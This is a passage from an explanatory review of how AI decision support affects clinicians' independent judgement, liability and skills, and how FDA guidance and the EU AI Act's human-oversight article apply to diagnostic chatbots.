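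In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held group interviews with three resident doctors and four nurses from an intensive care unit in Bristol. One doctor was very uncomfortable with a system that recommended actions and wanted to see the data and decide for themselves. Others were more open to advice. A second doctor would trust a list of factors supporting discharge more than a statement that the patient could leave, and a nurse thought colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this". The group therefore preferred evidence and suggestions to instructions, but only one participant clearly rejected recommended actions.

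The largest study of this question is Shared CAIRE, which Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, describe. Twenty-one UK clinicians in diabetes care or obstetrics each took three simulated cases, with actors playing the patients. The researchers had written the AI's output in advance. They compared six arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the clinician received |
|---|---|
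| No AI | The usual record and a conversation with the patient |
| Recommendation | The AI's advice alone |
| Information | Relevant facts and risk figures, with no advice |
| Both | Facts, risk figures and advice |
| AI chat, then approval | A decision that the AI and the patient had already agreed |
| AI chat, then consultation | A transcript of the AI's chat with the patient, plus facts and advice |

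The clinicians generally preferred information without advice, such as the risk of a uterine rupture but no recommendation on whether to operate. This saved them from looking up numbers and left the decision open. Two complained that they had to search the chat transcripts for useful facts.

Information without advice can still steer clinicians, because somebody chooses which figures to show. It does more to preserve their freedom to override the tool than to give them control over the evidence. One clinician who saw the information-only version described feeling guilty about disagreeing with the tool. Another, who had used that version and a chat version, felt like a "vessel" for passing on the AI's facts. The doctor in Clark and colleagues' study who wanted data also worried that a list of three options would stop her thinking of a fourth.

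A Norwegian project tried to leave more control with the clinician. In *Human-Driven Clinical Assessments*, Berge, Guribye and colleagues describe a tool for nurses who assess patients by telephone. It suggests topics to ask about, tracks what the nurse has covered and subtly marks dangerous combinations of symptoms, but the nurse runs the conversation. The researchers give no results, so it is unclear whether nurses who use the tool miss fewer emergencies.

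### Does advice reduce autonomy or increase it?

Persuasive dialogue could reduce a doctor's autonomy even if she can still reject the advice. An alert makes one claim and can't respond if she objects, but a chatbot can answer each objection she types. To her, this feels like changing her own mind, so neither she nor an auditor sees anything to correct. Grosser argues that LLMs add a risk because their plausible explanations can make them look more transparent than they are. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, people gave up right answers for wrong advice more often when they could chat with GPT-4 than when they saw only the advice.

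Doctors also persuade each other, and a doctor who changes her mind for a good reason has used her judgement. The concern is that dialogue with an AI may make her more confident without giving her good reasons. Good reasons should increase her agreement with the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong, whereas fluency should increase it about equally in both cases. Experiments by Marusich and colleagues and by Cusacovich and colleagues found about equal increases, though neither group tested open conversation with a chatbot.

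Good advice can also increase autonomy, because a doctor can't choose an option that she hasn't thought of. The Kenyan clinical officer who found a baby's heart murmur after an alert made her own decision, which she could not have made a few minutes earlier. In Shared CAIRE, one doctor felt more confident in a recommendation for which they might otherwise have phoned a diabetes specialist. Such support may allow a generalist working alone at night to make a decision instead of passing the patient on.

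This argument works best when the clinician can check the advice, as the officer did by listening to the baby's heart. Lawton and colleagues recommend that clinicians use AI only within their existing expertise and otherwise consult a human colleague. That is sensible in a hospital with specialists on call, but in a clinic with nobody to consult, following it would keep the tool from the people who could gain most from it.

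Letting doctors override an AI may harm patients if the AI is more accurate than they are. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor in 80. If the doctor's view always prevails, ten fewer patients get the right diagnosis than if the AI's view always does, and it would be hard to justify that to patients by appealing to professional autonomy. In the 2024 diagnostic trial, GPT-4 alone scored well above the physicians who were using it, which gives the argument some support.

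A hospital could also adopt a third rule, under which the doctor overrides the AI only when she has information that it lacks, such as that Mrs Ellis's calf is swollen. If she rescues 6 of the 8 cases and spoils 3 of the 18, 93 patients get the right diagnosis, more than under either of the other two rules. A hospital can find out whether overrides help only by recording them and following up the patients. Most of the available accuracy figures come from vignettes, where the doctor has no bedside knowledge to add.

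The argument also assumes that each decision has one right answer. One obstetric clinician in Shared CAIRE objected that the AI's advice on how a woman should give birth took no account of her traumatic previous delivery. Even perfect predictions of each option's medical risks would not determine which one she should choose.

### Who is responsible when they disagree?

All 21 clinicians in Shared CAIRE said they would be liable if a patient came to harm. The actors held the clinician responsible more often than the AI. Outside clinicians who reviewed transcripts of the consultations held the clinician responsible in 30 of 67 answers, more often than any other party. In the arrangement where the AI and patient had already agreed on a decision, every clinician still chose to see the patient. Delegating the conversation saves little time if clinicians insist on repeating it before they sign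 the result. However, physicians approved most of g-AMIE's messages after reviewing the transcripts.

Lawton and colleagues think the clinicians are right about UK law. Under the Bolam test, the court in a negligence case asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. Two doctors could therefore make opposite choices after the same AI advice and both meet the standard. But the test covers only the doctor's conduct. A patient who wants to claim against the AI's maker must normally rely on UK product liability law, which implements a 1985 European directive that is poorly suited to AI. The EU replaced that directive in 2024, after the UK had left.

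Lawton and colleagues call a clinician in this position a *liability sink*, by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer component. She takes blame that partly belongs to the people who designed, sold or bought the tool. An NHS employer would normally pay the damages, but the doctor can still lose her registration.

Disagreeing with the AI makes a doctor's legal position worse. If the AI suggests a clot, but she treats the patient for pneumonia and the patient dies, a lawyer will ask why she ignored the warning. If the AI had also suggested pneumonia, her mistake would look understandable.

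Experiments with mock jurors partly support this. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on treatment and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it. When it recommended non-standard care, they did not show a comparable preference for a doctor who rejected it and gave standard care. Lawton and colleagues cite the study as showing that jurors find it more reasonable to accept even non-standard advice than to reject it, but the study's published conclusion does not go that far.

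In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, and about 56% did if the radiologist had used no AI. Fewer sided with the patient if they also learned how often the AI's alarms were false. A hospital that records its tool's false alarm rate may protect its doctors as well as inform them. Both experiments used short written cases without group deliberation. In the UK, a judge rather than a jury would almost always decide such a claim.

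Fear of blame can lead to what Lawton and colleagues call *algorithmic deference*, in which a doctor may follow the AI despite thinking it is wrong, partly to protect herself. This differs from automation bias, in which she trusts the AI too much. Training her to spot errors wouldn't help with algorithmic deference, because she already thinks the AI is wrong. They cite an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 UK doctors in which 54% felt confident about ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. The simulated consultations suggest that ignoring such advice is harder in practice. One clinician kept second-guessing herself when the AI recommended a vaginal birth against clinical guidance.

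The same pressure can push a clinician towards better care. One diabetes clinician felt slightly under pressure to start insulin and would have been more comfortable continuing with changes to diet and exercise. Another felt bewildered by the AI's advice in the same scenario. The researchers described that advice as consistent with clinical guidance. Discomfort is therefore a poor sign that advice is bad, and telling clinicians to trust their instincts would not always help patients.

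Shared CAIRE's main proposal is that AI tools should give clinicians information but no recommendations until legislators have reformed product liability. This would probably reduce some of the pressure on doctors, but one who ignored a displayed 30% risk of embolism could face the same questions in court as one who ignored the words "consider embolism". Lawton and colleagues also suggest that hospitals ask for contracts in which the AI company shares the cost of harm from its recommendations, which wouldn't need new legislation. The MPS Foundation, which funded the study, is linked to an organisation that defends doctors against legal claims. The proposals suit doctors' interests, though that doesn't make them wrong.

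The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, issued more specific guidance in 2024. Under it, a doctor who follows an AI's advice should be ready to give a medical rationale, and one who departs from it should document why. Expecting reasons for both choices is fairer than questioning only the doctor who disagreed. But documenting a departure takes time, and a doctor in a hurry can avoid the extra note by agreeing with the AI.

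Patients may not know that their clinician is using AI. In 41 of the 53 Shared CAIRE consultations with actors, the clinician did not mention the AI. Most of the actors did not mind, though a few wondered what else they hadn't been told. Lawton and colleagues would let clinicians decide in most cases whether to tell patients about the AI, partly because patients could worry if the clinician openly disagreed with it.

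### Do clinicians lose skills?

Much of the evidence on deskilling is prediction. Some of the German physicians expected it, and Grosser notes that other researchers also describe it as a gradual, long-term risk. Senior clinicians in Shared CAIRE worried more about resident doctors, who might never acquire the skills their seniors had built up over years. Such a gap would be harder to detect than deskilling, because there would be no earlier performance to compare with.

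The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

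If exposure to AI caused that drop, it happened quickly and in doctors who already had the skill. But nobody randomly assigned them to use AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The system also marked places on a screen and involved no conversation. Searching a moving image is a different skill from thinking of possible diagnoses, and the latter may fade more slowly or not at all.

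Trials that measure doctors' performance only while they are using AI can't detect deskilling. To detect it, researchers could give doctors a chatbot for several months, then test them without it and compare them with doctors who never had one. Asking doctors for a diagnosis before they see the AI's might preserve their skill by making them use it, but that also needs testing.

### What the FDA leaves unregulated

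The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some software counts as a device. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision support from the definition, so its makers do not need FDA clearance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on the exclusion. The agency issued it on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, and FDA lists it as final. It is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law. Software must meet all four of these criteria:

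1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from systems that take measurements from the body.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
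4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion comes closest to protecting independent judgement. In FDA's March 2026 presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials connected this criterion to automation bias, which they said includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice appeared. They also said that urgency increases the bias because the user has less time to consider anything else. Software for time-critical decisions can therefore fail the fourth criterion however well it explains its recommendations.

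Software should also give professionals enough information to review. According to National Law Review, the FDA looks for the intended use and users, the inputs and their quality, a plain-language description of the methods, data sources, validation and limitations, and details specific to the patient. FDA officials added that makers should put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the user.

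### Would a chat answer about Mrs Ellis qualify?

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to help doctors with diagnosis, and Mrs Ellis's doctor asks it what could be wrong. The criteria would apply roughly as follows:

| Criterion | The chat is likely to meet it if | It is likely to fail if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | The doctor types in single readings of pulse and oxygen and the radiologist's written findings | The model analyses the X-ray or a heart tracing itself |
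| 2. Medical information | The answer draws on her history and recognised guidelines | Nobody can trace the information to accepted sources |
| 3. Support for a professional | It offers pneumonia and embolism as possibilities to consider | It tells the doctor to start antibiotics |
| 4. Independent review | The doctor can see the basis and has time to check it | The decision is urgent or the basis is hidden |

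An LLM that answers from its general training may have difficulty meeting the second criterion because it can't reliably identify the source of a statement. An LLM that retrieves guidelines and cites them is more likely to meet it.

The third criterion favours lists, including ranked ones, over a single answer. A list is a reasonable way to leave a choice open, but radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came as a list. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, FDA officials said that software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But the software has to estimate which alternatives are improbable, so a chatbot that wrongly ruled out embolism would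 show only pneumonia when the doctor needed to see both.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for Mrs Ellis's chatbot to meet. The officials said that software predicting a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events could qualify for the exception, but not if it predicted the risk over the next 24 hours. They similarly distinguished long-standing back pain from back pain after an injury. A possible clot in a breathless patient seems to count as urgent, so a chatbot intended for such cases would probably be a regulated device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

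Even without the urgency, it is unclear what "the basis" of a chat answer is. It could mean the medical grounds, such as recent surgery and a guideline on clots, which a chatbot can supply and the doctor can check. It could also mean how the model arrived at its answer, which its stated reasons may not accurately show. The FDA's request for methods, data and validation partly covers the second meaning, but those describe the system in general and would not tell the doctor why the chatbot put pneumonia first for Mrs Ellis.

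The criteria also suit software with a fixed task better than they suit a chatbot, which might list diagnoses in one reply, tell the doctor what to prescribe in the next and then interpret an X-ray. Whether software legally counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it to do, so a general-purpose chatbot that isn't offered for medical use may not count as one, even if doctors ask it the same questions. Covington points out that the guidance doesn't address AI or tools for patients. The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, so an assistant that advises Mrs Ellis directly can't use it.

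### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the oversight itself. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a human decision;
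- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it.

An AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot sold for diagnosing patients like Mrs Ellis would normally qualify. As in the United States, a general-purpose chatbot with no stated medical purpose might not.

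Article 14 clearly protects a doctor's freedom to override the AI. It does less to protect independent judgement, because doctors who know about a bias can still be swayed by it. Wrong advice still misled the AI-trained physicians in Lahore. A company could try to comply by adding a line of warning text or by asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, and the article doesn't specify which. It also has no explicit requirement to preserve doctors' skills or to show them the facts that a summary left out. The doctor who pressed "accept" for Mrs Ellis had a working reject button and may well have known about automation bias.

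These duties do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. They were due to start in August 2027, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. Makers of AI medical devices must still follow the EU's existing device rules, which cover safety and performance but have no equivalent of Article 14's list.
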